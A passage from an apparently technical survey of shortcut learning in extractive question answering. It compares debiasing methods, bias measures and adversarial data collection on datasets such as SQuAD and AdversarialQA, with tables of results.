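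Ko and colleagues obtained a much larger effect with position. For BERT trained only on SQuAD questions whose answers are in the first sentence, the product of experts raised F1 from 37.5 to 42.2, and Learned-Mixin raised it to 81.6 without an entropy penalty. The two methods differ because of the scale of the bias model's scores. In place of log b, Ko and colleagues used the share of answers in each sentence, so the score was 1 for words in the first sentence and 0 for all others. The product of experts therefore gives a first-sentence word e¹ ≈ 2.7 times the weight of any other word, which is far too little when every answer is in that sentence. Learned-Mixin multiplies the scores by g, which averaged 7.4, so the factor rises to about 1,600.

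The same method helped on other datasets when Ko and colleagues again trained only on examples with the answer in the first sentence. F1 rose from 28.0 to 44.5 on NewsQA and from 56.8 to 72.8 on Natural Questions. They trained and tested each model on the same dataset, so these results don't measure transfer between datasets.

Learned-Mixin's gains were no larger than those from shuffling the sentences of the training passages, although Ko and colleagues object that shuffling damages passages whose sentences depend on each other. On the full SQuAD training set, where BERT shows no position bias, Learned-Mixin made almost no difference, scoring 88.4 compared with 88.6 for ordinary training.

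### Naming the bias and choosing the settings

All of these methods require someone to know the bias in advance and build a bias model that uses it and little else. If the bias model is too weak, as with reweighting on SQuAD, the training hardly changes. If it is too capable, it also answers questions by understanding the passage, and the main model learns less from those examples too.

Choosing the settings raises a similar difficulty. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues got 69.3% on HANS with their default γ of 2, up from 61.9% with ordinary training. When they chose γ by its score on HANS, as Clark and colleagues had done with w, accuracy rose to 72.0%. They also tested models on 12 datasets for inference and related tasks, but not on question answering. The results were mostly gains of one or two points, but they had adjusted the settings to each dataset's development examples. A user who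 doesn't know what the next dataset will look like can't do this.

### Losing useful training examples

Clark and colleagues note that their approach "effectively reduces the amount of training data". How much it removes depends on how many examples the bias model solves. In *Improving QA Generalization by Concurrent Modeling of Multiple Biases*, a bias model that saw only the most similar sentence solved 51.9% of SQuAD. Suppose that it gave the correct word 0.9 on those examples and 0.1 on the others. Reweighting would keep

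0.519 × 0.1 + 0.481 × 0.9 ≈ 0.48

of the original weight, and 89% of what remained would be on questions that the bias model can't solve. The main model would then train mostly on examples in which the most similar sentence is not enough, although in SQuAD it usually contains the answer. Shinoda and colleagues found with position that too many counterexamples lower a model's score on the ordinary cases.

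In natural language inference, Utama and colleagues found that training BERT with a product of experts raised its accuracy on HANS but lowered its in-domain accuracy by 1.6 points, mainly on examples that the bias model could solve. The main model had relied on the bias model for part of the task. Adding the bias model back at test time restored in-domain accuracy, but the HANS score fell back to its original level.

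The problem is worse when most examples are biased. In Quora Question Pairs, a dataset for detecting paraphrases, a bias model using only word overlap correctly classified almost 80% of the training examples. On true paraphrases, BERT's in-domain accuracy fell from 88.4% to 80.8% with the product of experts and to 85.0% with confidence regularisation. Even confidence regularisation had too few unbiased examples to learn from, because most of its training targets gave the two labels nearly equal probability.

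These methods also assume that the main model would use the bias wherever the bias gives the correct answer. Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2021), in *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances*, tested this in natural language inference and fact checking. They took examples that both BERT and a bias model got right, removed one word at a time, and recorded how much each model's score for the correct label changed. In about a third to a half of the examples, the two models depended on clearly different words. In one, the bias model relied mostly on "never" to predict a contradiction, while BERT also used "worked" in the other sentence. Giving such an example less weight wastes it, since BERT was already using better evidence. But Amirkhani and Pilehvar add that different evidence isn't always better, because the main model may be using another bias.

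Clark and colleagues suggest that an ideal method would keep these examples and make the model solve them in some other way. They suspect that this would require control over how the model handles each example, which a change to the loss doesn't give.

### Debiasing after training

Two methods from 2026 leave the training objective alone, so they don't discard any training examples. Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, start from a model after fine-tuning and undo part of the change. For each matrix of parameters, they subtract the values before fine-tuning from those after it, and split the difference into simple components:

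ΔW = W_after − W_before = Σᵢ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ

This is a singular value decomposition. Each component changes the matrix in one direction, and σᵢ is the size of that change. Sun and Troitskii keep the k largest components and add only those to W_before. This requires no bias model or further training.

They tested three language models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on four classification datasets and measured the accuracy gap between examples where a shortcut works and examples where it fails. Keeping 5% to 20% of the components reduced this gap by 23% to 68% and lowered accuracy by less than 2 points. Keeping random components or the smallest ones worked less well. They propose that fine-tuning stores the task mostly in the large components and the shortcut mostly in the small ones, but they infer this from the scores without having examined the components directly.

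Another possible explanation is that the method moves the model back towards its state before fine-tuning. To show that this can happen, Sun and Troitskii added a marker to every negative film review in a training set. The fine-tuned model relied on the marker and scored 51% on a test where the marker was useless. Keeping only 5% of the components raised accuracy to 87%, close to the original model's 88%. Sun and Troitskii can't tell how much of the improvement on the other datasets has the same cause.

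The experiments covered one shortcut per dataset and did not measure the effect on any others. They also did not include unseen datasets or extractive question answering. The researchers chose how many components to keep based on the results, which requires test examples sorted by whether the shortcut works.

Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, change the input instead of the model. One of their tasks is to judge whether a solution to a maths problem is correct. The shortcut is the user's opinion at the end: that the solution is correct, that it is incorrect, or that the user is unsure. Their method makes a version of the input with each opinion and averages the model's predictions:

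f(x) = Σₛ wₛ(x) · M(τ(x, s))

Here τ(x, s) is the input x edited to state opinion s, M is the model's predicted probability that the solution is correct, and the weights wₛ sum to 1. For example, a model might predict 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5 for the three opinions. With equal weights, the average is 0.53 whichever opinion the user gave.

Weighting the edited inputs equally removes the influence of the opinion. It also ranks the solutions as well as possible under Matton and colleagues' assumptions, but the probabilities can be too high or too low. A more complex version weights each edited input by the probability the model assigns to its text. Matton and colleagues also give checks for choosing between the two versions, and these need no labelled data.

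They fine-tuned six models on data in which the shortcut usually agreed with the label, then reversed that relation in the test data. They report AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. On the maths task, the average rose from 0.06 to 0.73 when fine-tuning covered the input text as well as the label. On a task that involved telling attorneys from paralegals, with gender as the shortcut, it rose from 0.27 to 0.93, close to the 0.94 of models trained on balanced data. Without any fine-tuning, scores rose from 0.11 to 0.61 on the maths task and from 0.76 to 0.79 on the attorney task.

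Matton and colleagues tested one shortcut per task and did not test on unseen datasets. Their method still requires someone to name the shortcut and list its possible values, and it runs the model once for each value. They did not try it on extractive question answering. In that task, the answer's position would be fairly easy to change by reordering the passage's sentences. Word overlap with the question would be harder to change, because an editor would have to reword the evidence for the answer without changing its meaning.

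## Whether less reliance on a bias means better scores on unseen datasets

Models that rely less on a bias do not always score higher on unseen datasets, although researchers often treat a higher score as a sign that a model has stopped relying on a bias. Mikula and colleagues measured reliance and scores separately in the same models. They applied three debiasing methods to BERT, targeting six biases one at a time, which gave 18 debiased models. Reliance on the targeted bias fell in 13 of them, though sometimes by only a tenth of a point. Of those 13, the average score on three unseen datasets rose for seven and fell for six.

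### Measuring reliance on one bias

Their measure is called Prediction bias. It is the gap in a model's accuracy between questions that a bias helps with and questions that it doesn't, with a margin for chance. The calculation has five steps:

1. Choose a heuristic that gives each question a number. For the bias towards answers near question words, this is the number of words between the answer and the nearest question word.
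2. Split the questions into two groups at a threshold, for example seven words.
3. Draw 800 questions at random from each group and calculate the model's exact match (EM) on them. Repeat this 100 times.
4. For each group, find the range that contains the middle 95% of the 100 scores. The Prediction bias is the distance from the bottom of the higher range to the top of the lower one, or zero if the ranges overlap.
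5. Try other thresholds and keep the one with the largest gap.

As a formula, with "easy" for the group with the higher scores and "hard" for the other:

Prediction bias = max(0, lower bound of easy − upper bound of hard)

The seven-word threshold puts 1,651 of SQuAD's development questions in the hard group and the other 8,919 in the easy group. BERT-Base, the smaller version of BERT, has an EM of 70.7 on the hard group and a Prediction bias of 8.6 when fine-tuned on SQuAD. Prediction bias includes only the part of the gap between the two groups' scores that chance is unlikely to explain. With samples of 800 questions, each group's score varies by about 3 points in either direction, so the two averages are about 14 points apart.

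Some questions are harder for everyone, so Mikula and colleagues also calculated a human Prediction bias by comparing SQuAD's annotators with each other. This bias was only 0.3 for word distance, and human EM on the hard group was 81.1. People find answers far from the question's words almost as easy as closer ones, so nearly all of BERT's 8.6-point bias probably comes from a shortcut.

The table gives the results for the six biases. Keyword similarity compares the question with the answer itself and gives rare words more weight.

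| Bias | What the heuristic measures | Questions in the hard group | BERT's EM on them | Prediction bias of BERT | Prediction bias of humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length | Words in the answer | 3,124 | 69.0 | 12.5 | 13.6 |
| Word distance | Words between the answer and the nearest question word | 1,651 | 70.7 | 8.6 | 0.3 |
| Keyword similarity | Similarity of question and answer | 954 | 75.4 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
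| Matching entities | Names in the passage of the type the question asks for | 5,006 | 78.6 | 2.5 | 0.7 |
| Shared words | Words that occur in both question and passage | 3,281 | 77.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Subject position | Whether the answer comes before or after the question's subject | 1,672 | 79.2 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

Mikula and colleagues also measured a seventh bias, the position of the answer's sentence in the passage. BERT's Prediction bias for this position was zero, which agrees with Ko and colleagues' finding that ordinary SQuAD training produces no position gap. There was nothing to remove, so the debiasing experiments did not target this bias.

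Answer length has the largest gap in the table, but the human gap is even larger. A narrower gap can also mean either that a model has improved on hard questions or that it has got worse on easy ones, so Mikula and colleagues report the score on the hard group alongside every Prediction bias.

### Comparing pretrained models

Mikula and colleagues first fine-tuned five pretrained models on SQuAD without debiasing, then tested them on Natural Questions, TriviaQA and AdversarialQA, a dataset of questions that people wrote to fool a model. The table gives each model's Prediction bias, averaged over all seven biases, and its average F1 on the three unseen datasets.

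| Pretrained model | Average Prediction bias | Average F1 on unseen datasets |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 4.0 | 47.9 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 3.5 | 53.2 |
| ELECTRA-Base | 3.4 | 52.5 |
| T5-Large | 3.0 | 61.3 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 2.8 | 58.3 |

Models with less bias mostly scored higher on the unseen datasets. The main exception is T5-Large, which writes out its answer instead of marking a span. It had the highest score but slightly more bias than RoBERTa-Large.

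These results don't show that lower reliance caused the higher scores. RoBERTa-Large has more parameters than BERT-Base and was pretrained on more text, and either difference could both improve reading comprehension and reduce the use of shortcuts. Testing whether reliance itself affects scores requires changing it while keeping the pretrained model the same.

Leaving SQuAD out of training does not reliably prevent its biases either. T0, which was trained on many tasks but not on SQuAD, had an average Prediction bias of 5.1, higher than any of the fine-tuned models. Flan-T5, which was trained on more than 1,800 tasks including SQuAD, had an average of 2.3, close to the 2.2 for humans.

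### Debiasing the same model

Mikula and colleagues then applied three methods to BERT-Base: Learned-Mixin, confidence regularisation, and resampling, which balances the two groups by repeating examples. The first two methods need a bias model, for which they trained a separate BERT from scratch on the easy group. Each row of the table averages six models, one for each targeted bias, and the bias and EM columns refer to the bias each model was meant to avoid.

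| Method | Prediction bias | EM on the hard group | Change in F1 on unseen datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.7 | 75.1 | – |
| Resampling | 2.9 | 74.4 | −0.45 |
| Learned-Mixin | 2.3 | 71.6 | −5.31 |
| Confidence regularisation | 4.6 | 76.1 | +2.33 |

The more a method reduced the bias, the worse it did on unseen datasets. Learned-Mixin halved the average Prediction bias and lost more than 5 points of F1. Confidence regularisation hardly changed the bias and was the only method whose scores improved on average. Resampling was the only method that lowered the targeted bias in all six cases, but its scores did not improve on average.

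The scores on unseen datasets follow the EM on the hard group more closely than they follow the gap. Confidence regularisation raised both the unseen-dataset scores and the hard-group EM, and the other two methods lowered both. Three methods are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense because the hard-group score measures how often a model succeeds without help from the bias, whereas the gap also depends on how well it does with that help.

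In an extreme case, Learned-Mixin reduced the Prediction bias for answer length from 12.5 to 0.9, far below the human 13.6. EM on long answers rose by only 1.4 points, so most of the reduction must have come from a drop of about 10 points on the easier questions, those with short answers. The model's F1 on Natural Questions fell by 19.7.

Confidence regularisation had the opposite result for word distance. The Prediction bias rose from 8.6 to 9.7, while F1 rose by 7.5 on Natural Questions and by 2.8 on average across the three datasets. The better score on Natural Questions therefore can't come from having less of this bias. The model also got better at finding distant answers, with EM on the hard group rising from 70.7 to 71.6, but it improved more on the easy group, so the gap between them grew.

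### Why confidence regularisation gained

Most of the change in each method's average score comes from Natural Questions. Confidence regularisation gained 5.9 points on that dataset and 1.3 on TriviaQA, but lost 0.2 on AdversarialQA. Learned-Mixin lost almost 14 points on Natural Questions, 1.9 on TriviaQA and 0.2 on AdversarialQA. Without Natural Questions, both methods' average scores would be close to that of ordinary training.

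Confidence regularisation also raised scores on Natural Questions whichever bias it targeted, by 3.9 to 7.5 points. If removing a particular bias had caused the gain, its size should have depended more on the choice of bias. A more likely cause is something all six models shared. They learned from a teacher's probabilities instead of a single correct answer, and they trained for 20,000 to 30,000 steps, compared with at most 10,000 for ordinary fine-tuning. Training a model with the same teacher but no bias model would help settle this, but Mikula and colleagues don't report this experiment.

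The results also depend on the methods' settings. Mikula and colleagues tuned both methods on the word-distance bias, partly by the score on AdversarialQA, which was therefore not completely unseen. Both methods did best on the bias used for tuning. Learned-Mixin lost 1.3 points on average when it targeted word distance, but between 3.6 and 8.2 when it targeted the other biases. Better settings for each bias might have reduced these losses. Such settings would be hard to find in practice, since the best strength for the entropy penalty was 0.4 in these experiments and 2.0 in Clark and colleagues' experiments on AddSent.

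The bias models often gave the correct answer a probability close to 1 on the easy examples, which pushes the main model away from correct predictions there. Mikula and colleagues had to scale these probabilities down before either method worked well, and the best scale differed between biases.

### Effects on other biases

A model that stops using one shortcut may rely more on another. Mikula and colleagues checked for this by measuring all the biases in each of the 18 debiased models. The table shows the change in Prediction bias, in points, for five of these models, with the bias each model was meant to avoid in bold.

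| Method | Answer length | Word distance | Keyword similarity | Matching entities | Shared words | Subject position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | **−5.6** | +0.4 | −1.8 | +1.6 | −0.3 | +0.8 |
| Resampling | +0.5 | +0.7 | +0.7 | 0.0 | **−0.8** | +0.4 |
| Learned-Mixin | +3.0 | +2.2 | **−2.6** | −1.5 | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| Learned-Mixin | +4.9 | +3.2 | +0.7 | +0.5 | +1.8 | **+1.7** |
| Confidence regularisation | −0.6 | +1.4 | −2.6 | +1.9 | +0.6 | **−0.8** |

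When Learned-Mixin targeted keyword similarity, it completely removed the gap for that bias, but reliance on word distance rose by 2.2 points. When it targeted subject position, reliance on all six biases rose, including subject position.

For each of the 18 models, the table includes five biases that the model did not target, which gives 90 measurements. Reliance rose in 51 of them, fell in 36 and stayed the same in three. The increases were most consistent for word distance, the largest bias that humans don't share. Reliance on it rose in 13 of the 15 models that targeted a different bias. A method can therefore reduce a model's reliance on the target bias while its reliance on its most serious shortcut increases.

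Training a model to avoid one bias can also reduce its reliance on another. Reliance on keyword similarity fell in 12 of the 15 models trained to avoid a different bias, probably because the heuristics overlap. For example, a short answer has less room for words that also occur in the question.

Some of the smaller changes are probably due to chance, because Mikula and colleagues trained each model only once. The measure also makes increases easier to see than decreases, because a bias that starts at 1.0 can fall by at most 1.0 but can rise by any amount.

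Research on other tasks has found the same problem. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) warns that removing known shortcuts can lead a model to use others that nobody has identified. *MiMu* (2025), which proposes a way to train against several shortcuts at once, cites an earlier finding that reducing one shortcut amplifies others.

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) uses a simple linear model, in which the effects of different shortcuts add up, to show why reducing reliance on one bias may not improve scores on unseen datasets. As an invented example, suppose that a positive total means a correct answer and that the real evidence contributes +1. On one question, a type-matching shortcut adds 2 and a word-distance shortcut subtracts 2.5. The total is 1 + 2 − 2.5 = 0.5, so the answer is correct. If training removes the type-matching shortcut, the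 total becomes 1 − 2.5 = −1.5 and the answer is wrong.

On another question, both shortcuts mislead the model. The total is 1 − 2 − 2.5 = −3.5 before the change and −1.5 after it, so the model is still wrong but closer to the right answer. Alavi proves that removing more shortcuts never lowers accuracy on the worst-affected group of examples, although it can lower accuracy on other groups. Alavi's experiments with simulated data and images are consistent with this, but none tested question answering. An unseen dataset contains many such groups, so a model's average score on it could rise or fall.

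### How a shared bias can raise a score

A model can also score well on an unseen dataset because its shortcut still works there. Suppose that a bias helps with a share q of the questions in a dataset. The model's score is

score = q × E + (1 − q) × H

where E is its accuracy on the questions that the bias helps with and H is its accuracy on the rest. In an invented example, an ordinary model has E = 80 and H = 40. A debiased model has E = 72 and H = 60, so it is much better at questions where the shortcut fails and somewhat worse at the others.

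If the bias helps with 50% of the questions in a new dataset, the ordinary model scores 60 and the debiased one scores 66. If it helps with 85%, the ordinary model scores 74 and the debiased one 70.2. The two score the same at about 71%. Which model scores higher depends only on the mixture of questions. In SQuAD, 84% of answers are within seven words of a question word, so the model that relies on the shortcut would score higher on a new dataset with a similar mixture.

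In practice, this depends on whether the datasets share biases. To test that, Mikula and colleagues trained a separate RoBERTa-Large model on each of four datasets and measured each model's Prediction bias on the same SQuAD questions.

| Trained on | Answer length | Word distance | Keyword similarity | Matching entities | Shared words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 10.9 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
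| AdversarialQA | 12.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Natural Questions | 8.2 | 3.6 | 0.0 | 5.4 | 0.0 |
| TriviaQA | 43.2 | 5.2 | 4.8 | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| Humans | 13.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

The models trained on Natural Questions and TriviaQA were not trained on SQuAD, but both did considerably worse when the answer was far from the question's words in the passage. The TriviaQA model was more biased than the SQuAD model on all five features. The Natural Questions model relied much more than the SQuAD model on the passage having few names of the right type. This fits Wu and colleagues' earlier result, in which a bias model answered almost half of Natural Questions using only the question word and the passage.

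Part of this similarity could come from pretraining, which all four models shared. But the gap for word distance ranges from 1.7 to 5.2 points, so the fine-tuning data also has an effect. Shinoda and colleagues provide independent evidence of shared biases, since they found examples in both SQuAD and Natural Questions that a model could solve with the same three shortcuts.

Of the other three datasets, only AdversarialQA produced a model that relied less than the SQuAD model on every bias that exceeded the human level. Its model had a smaller gap but also scored lower on the hard questions, with an EM of 80.1 on SQuAD's distant answers, compared with 82.4 for the SQuAD model.

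### Ranking models by score and by reliance

If a dataset shares SQuAD's biases, a score on it may not show which models rely on them. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) tested this with ten question-answering models in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Prediction Shortcuts?*. They ranked the models by EM on each of five unseen datasets, and again by how little the models relied on five shortcuts: word distance, matching entities, keyword matches, shared words and answer length. They measured reliance much as Mikula and colleagues did, but expressed it as a percentage of the model's accuracy instead of in points.

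To compare two rankings, they used Kendall's tau. This takes every possible pair of models and checks whether both rankings put the same one ahead:

τ = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / all pairs

The rank correlation is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. For example, the two rankings order T5-Large and ELECTRA-Large differently. The first puts T5-Large ahead because it scores 67.8 on Natural Questions, compared with 62.2 for ELECTRA-Large. The second puts ELECTRA-Large ahead because it loses an average of 3.61% of its accuracy when shortcuts don't apply, compared with 4.65% for T5-Large.

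Ten models make 45 pairs. The Natural Questions ranking and the shortcut ranking put 24 pairs in the same order and 20 in opposite orders, and one pair is tied in the shortcut ranking. This gives τ = (24 − 20) / 45 ≈ 0.09, with or without the usual correction for ties. A model's score on Natural Questions therefore gives almost no information about how much it relies on these shortcuts.

Štefánik and colleagues also trained RoBERTa-Large on each dataset and measured its reliance on the shortcuts in SQuAD. The table shows both results.

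| Dataset | Agreement between its ranking and the shortcut ranking (τ) | Average reliance of a model trained on it |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 15.28% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 2.79% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.09% |
| SQuAD validation | 0.70 | 3.17% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.21% |
| Natural Questions | 0.09 | 3.22% |

The published paper gives two different values of τ for TriviaQA (0.81 in its figure and 0.87 in its table) and for AdversarialQA (0.76 in the figure and 0.78 in the table). Recalculating τ from the ranks printed in the paper gives the figure's values, so the table's values are probably mistakes.

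Scores on Natural Questions and SearchQA were much worse indicators of how much a model relied on the known shortcuts than scores on SQuAD's own validation set, although in-domain scores are supposed to be the weaker test. Most of the gains and losses in Mikula and colleagues' debiasing experiments came from Natural Questions, so those changes are even less likely to have reflected reliance on the shortcuts.

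With only ten models, small differences in τ mean little. Reversing the order of one pair of models changes τ by about 0.04, so the difference between TriviaQA's 0.81 and SQuAD's 0.70 amounts to two or three pairs. Two unrelated rankings of ten models often have a τ at least 0.25 from zero by chance. The difference between the top four datasets and the bottom two is much more convincing.

The choice of models could also have affected the result. Štefánik and colleagues trained five of the models and downloaded five other popular ones. The downloaded models were all trained on SQuAD2, which includes unanswerable questions, so they may sometimes give no answer when there is one. For the five models that Štefánik and colleagues trained, τ calculated from the reported scores is 1 for SQuAD validation, 0.8 for TriviaQA, 0.4 for Natural Questions and 0 for SearchQA, so Natural Questions and SearchQA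 still have the lowest values.

However, this comparison favors SQuAD's validation set. The measure of reliance uses the same validation questions as the in-domain score, so a quirk of those questions can affect both rankings. Scores on the unseen datasets come from different questions.

Agreement also varied by shortcut. For the first four datasets in the table, τ was between 0.72 and 0.82 for word distance but no higher than 0.29 for answer length. On Natural Questions, τ for answer length was −0.47, so models with higher scores tended to rely more on answers being short. A shared bias would produce this pattern, but so could differences in how annotators chose the length of answers.

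Štefánik and colleagues suggest that unusual formats may explain the two poor results. SearchQA's passages contain markers between search snippets, and those in Natural Questions contain references within the text. A model may score higher because it handles these features better, whether or not it relies on shortcuts.

### Good tests and good training data

Ranking models by their TriviaQA scores came closest to ranking them by their reliance on shortcuts, but RoBERTa-Large relied on SQuAD's shortcuts almost five times as much when trained on TriviaQA as when trained on SQuAD. Training on SearchQA had about the same effect, and SearchQA scores were a poor test of shortcut reliance. Natural Questions was the worst test, yet the model trained on it relied on shortcuts about as much as the SQuAD model. A dataset can therefore help detect reliance on shortcuts even if training on it doesn't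 prevent that reliance.

The factor of five may be too high. The paper gives the SQuAD model's average reliance as 3.17% in one place and 3.93% in another, and the higher figure makes the factor about four. Expressing reliance as a percentage of accuracy also makes weak models look more reliant on a bias. In Mikula and colleagues' results, the TriviaQA and SQuAD models had similar gaps for word distance, 5.2 and 4.8 points. But the TriviaQA model's accuracy on SQuAD was much lower, so its gap was about 9% of its score, compared with 5.5% for the SQuAD model.

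Answer length probably also explains much of the difference. In Mikula and colleagues' test, it accounted for about two thirds of the TriviaQA model's total Prediction bias. A model trained on trivia answers, which are mostly short names, has little practice in marking a long phrase exactly as SQuAD's annotators did. This is a weakness on SQuAD, but it is different from ignoring the question.

### Other explanations for the results

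The main result does not depend on answer length, a bias that could distort the comparison of debiasing methods because the human gap for it is as large as BERT's. Without answer length, the average Prediction bias for the other five targets is 3.1 for ordinary fine-tuning, 2.1 for resampling, 2.6 for Learned-Mixin and 3.3 for confidence regularisation. The average changes on unseen datasets are then about 0, −4.8 and +2.3 points for the three debiasing methods, respectively. Resampling now reduces bias most but still brings no gain on unseen datasets, while confidence regularisation, the only method that gains, still doesn't reduce bias.

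A harder problem is that few shortcuts are known. Mikula and colleagues measured seven, and Štefánik and colleagues found only five that were significant in most of their models. A debiasing method could improve a model's score by reducing its reliance on an unmeasured bias. The results therefore show that less reliance on the measured biases doesn't explain the gains, but less reliance on some other bias still might.

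Both groups also measured reliance only on SQuAD. A model that uses word distance on SQuAD might use it less on Natural Questions, where the passages look different. Researchers could split Natural Questions by the same heuristics and check whether a debiased model gained on the questions that fit the bias or on those that contradict it. Gains mainly on the questions that fit the bias would be direct evidence that a shared shortcut had raised the score. For now, this explanation is based on the combined findings that the datasets teach similar shortcuts and that scores can rise while reliance on them stays the same or grows.

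Large language models may also score well on an unseen dataset by using knowledge they already have. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) gave models 1,519 yes/no questions from BioASQ without the research abstracts that contain the evidence, and the models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance. On the three newest test sets, a simple classifier given only the questions did no better than always choosing the most common answer, so the wording of the questions did not seem to reveal the answers. The paper also found no sign that the models had memorised the dataset, and it concludes that they most likely used their knowledge of biomedicine. A debiasing method that changed how such a model reads passages might have little effect on its score, because the model can answer many of the questions without the passages.

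## Training on questions written to fool a model

Learned-Mixin, confidence regularisation and resampling each address one bias, which someone must identify in advance. Adversarial data collection avoids both limits by rewarding people for writing questions that a live model gets wrong. For example, writers can paraphrase if the model relies on matching words, or choose a passage with several dates if it relies on there being only one. A question earns no reward if any of the model's shortcuts can solve it, so the successful questions should be counterexamples to all of these shortcuts, including those that no researcher has noticed.

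However, a model can also fail because a question requires arithmetic, is oddly worded or has a debatable answer, and the question's writer gets the same reward in every case.

### Three models in the loop

In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) collected questions written to fool BiDAF, BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large, all trained on SQuAD. A worker read a SQuAD passage, wrote a question and highlighted the answer. The model's answer counted as correct if its F1 against the worker's was above 40%, and the worker then had to try again. For example, "New York City" counted as correct when the worker had highlighted "New York". Workers fooled BiDAF 59.4% of the time, BERT 47.1% and RoBERTa 44.0%.

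For the validation and test sets, Bartolo and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of three other people could answer. Each model's set has 10,000 training questions and 1,000 each for validation and testing. Together the three sets form AdversarialQA.

Some of the questions fool a model only because of quirks in one training run. When Bartolo and colleagues retrained BERT on the same data with a different random seed, it answered 19.7% of the BERT validation questions exactly right, although the copy that the workers had tried to fool got none exactly right.

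To see what models learn from these questions, they trained each model on 10,000 of these questions and compared it with a model trained on 10,000 SQuAD questions about the same passages. The table gives BERT's F1 scores.

| Trained on questions from | SQuAD | Fooled BiDAF | Fooled BERT | Fooled RoBERTa | DROP | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 82.7 | 49.3 | 27.3 | 23.0 | 28.9 | 68.2 |
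| Fooled BiDAF | 80.6 | 61.1 | 48.8 | 42.5 | 50.6 | 69.8 |
| Fooled BERT | 75.7 | 57.5 | 47.9 | 40.0 | 47.6 | 65.7 |
| Fooled RoBERTa | 71.7 | 52.0 | 45.9 | 41.2 | 47.4 | 62.4 |

Training BERT on questions that had fooled BiDAF, the weakest of the three models, lowered its score by only 2.1 points on SQuAD and raised it by 1.6 on Natural Questions. Training it on questions that had fooled RoBERTa lowered its scores by 11.0 and 5.8 points, respectively. All three training sets brought large gains on DROP, but DROP's makers had also used BiDAF when collecting questions, so DROP is partly another test on adversarial questions. Bartolo and colleagues also tuned the models on separate questions from DROP and Natural Questions, so neither dataset was completely unseen.

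BiDAF itself learned almost nothing from the questions that had fooled it. When it was trained on them instead of SQuAD, its F1 fell from 54.3 to 20.9 on SQuAD, and from 15.7 to 11.6 even on new questions of the same kind.

The drop in SQuAD scores disappeared when Bartolo and colleagues added the adversarial questions to all of SQuAD instead of training on them alone. With the RoBERTa set added, BERT's score went from 86.9 to 87.1 on SQuAD and from 28.9 to 47.8 on questions that had fooled RoBERTa.

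### How a stronger model changes the questions

Bartolo and colleagues examined 100 questions from each dataset. In SQuAD, 57% of the answers appeared in the passage in nearly the same words as the question, compared with 42% in Natural Questions and only 8% in the set that had fooled BiDAF. The longest run of words shared by question and passage averaged 3.0 in SQuAD, 2.2 in the BiDAF set and 2.0 in the RoBERTa set. Answers averaged 2.6 words in SQuAD and 3.2 in the RoBERTa set, where fewer were dates, names or numbers.

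The questions also reflect each model's weaknesses. Comparisons, such as which of two events came first, make up 11% of the questions that fooled BiDAF, but 1% of those that fooled BERT and 3% of those that fooled RoBERTa, probably because BiDAF is worse at them. They make up 60% of the DROP sample, which may be why training on the BiDAF set prepared models best for DROP.

People found the questions harder too, with an F1 of 78.5 on the BiDAF test set and 73.7 on the RoBERTa set. A set that is difficult for models is therefore not always easy for people. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (2024) proposes a score based on the gap between human and model performance, and finds that Bamboogle, one of the benchmarks it compares, contains questions on which models do better than people.

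### A randomised comparison

Different workers wrote SQuAD's questions several years earlier, so a comparison with SQuAD can't isolate the effect of having a model in the loop. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, removed this difference by randomly assigning workers to three groups. One group tried to fool BERT-Large, another tried to fool ELECTRA-Large, and the third wrote questions without a model.

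All three groups worked from the same 10,000 passages, each the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article, and wrote five questions per passage. They received nearly identical instructions and the same base pay of $0.75 per passage. Workers writing against a model earned another $0.15 for each question that fooled it, so they could double their pay. Both models had been trained on 23,100 examples from a version of Natural Questions. The study took seven months, cost about $50,000 and produced more than 150,000 questions from 741 writers.

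Kaushik and colleagues also matched the training sets. If two of the five questions about a passage fooled BERT, they put those two in the first set, two random questions from the same group of workers in the second, and two random questions from the group without a model in the third. The three sets had about 11,300 questions each and the same number of questions about each passage. They built three sets of about 14,600 questions each for ELECTRA in the same way. They then trained BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA ten times each on every set.

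Training on adversarial questions generally improved scores on other adversarial questions. RoBERTa trained on questions that had fooled BERT scored 21.9 EM on the RoBERTa part of AdversarialQA, compared with 12.8 after training on ordinary questions. It also scored 30.2 rather than 20.0 on the BERT part, and 46.3 rather than 40.0 on the BiDAF part. BERT gained less, and on the BiDAF part it scored lower after training on adversarial questions (25.1) than on ordinary ones (30.1).

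The results on twelve datasets from the MRQA collection were very different. The table gives EM for BERT, with averages calculated from the reported scores.

| Test dataset | Questions that fooled BERT | Random questions from the same workers | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ | 23.5 | 30.3 | 35.1 |
| DROP | 11.5 | 14.4 | 14.6 |
| DuoRC | 20.3 | 26.7 | 31.7 |
| RelationExtraction | 51.5 | 61.3 | 63.2 |
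| RACE | 15.1 | 18.4 | 19.7 |
| TextbookQA | 16.7 | 21.9 | 26.0 |
| HotpotQA | 27.2 | 37.5 | 41.2 |
| Natural Questions | 28.0 | 36.7 | 39.3 |
| NewsQA | 22.7 | 29.6 | 32.0 |
| SearchQA | 6.1 | 8.6 | 10.6 |
| SQuAD | 42.6 | 51.9 | 56.4 |
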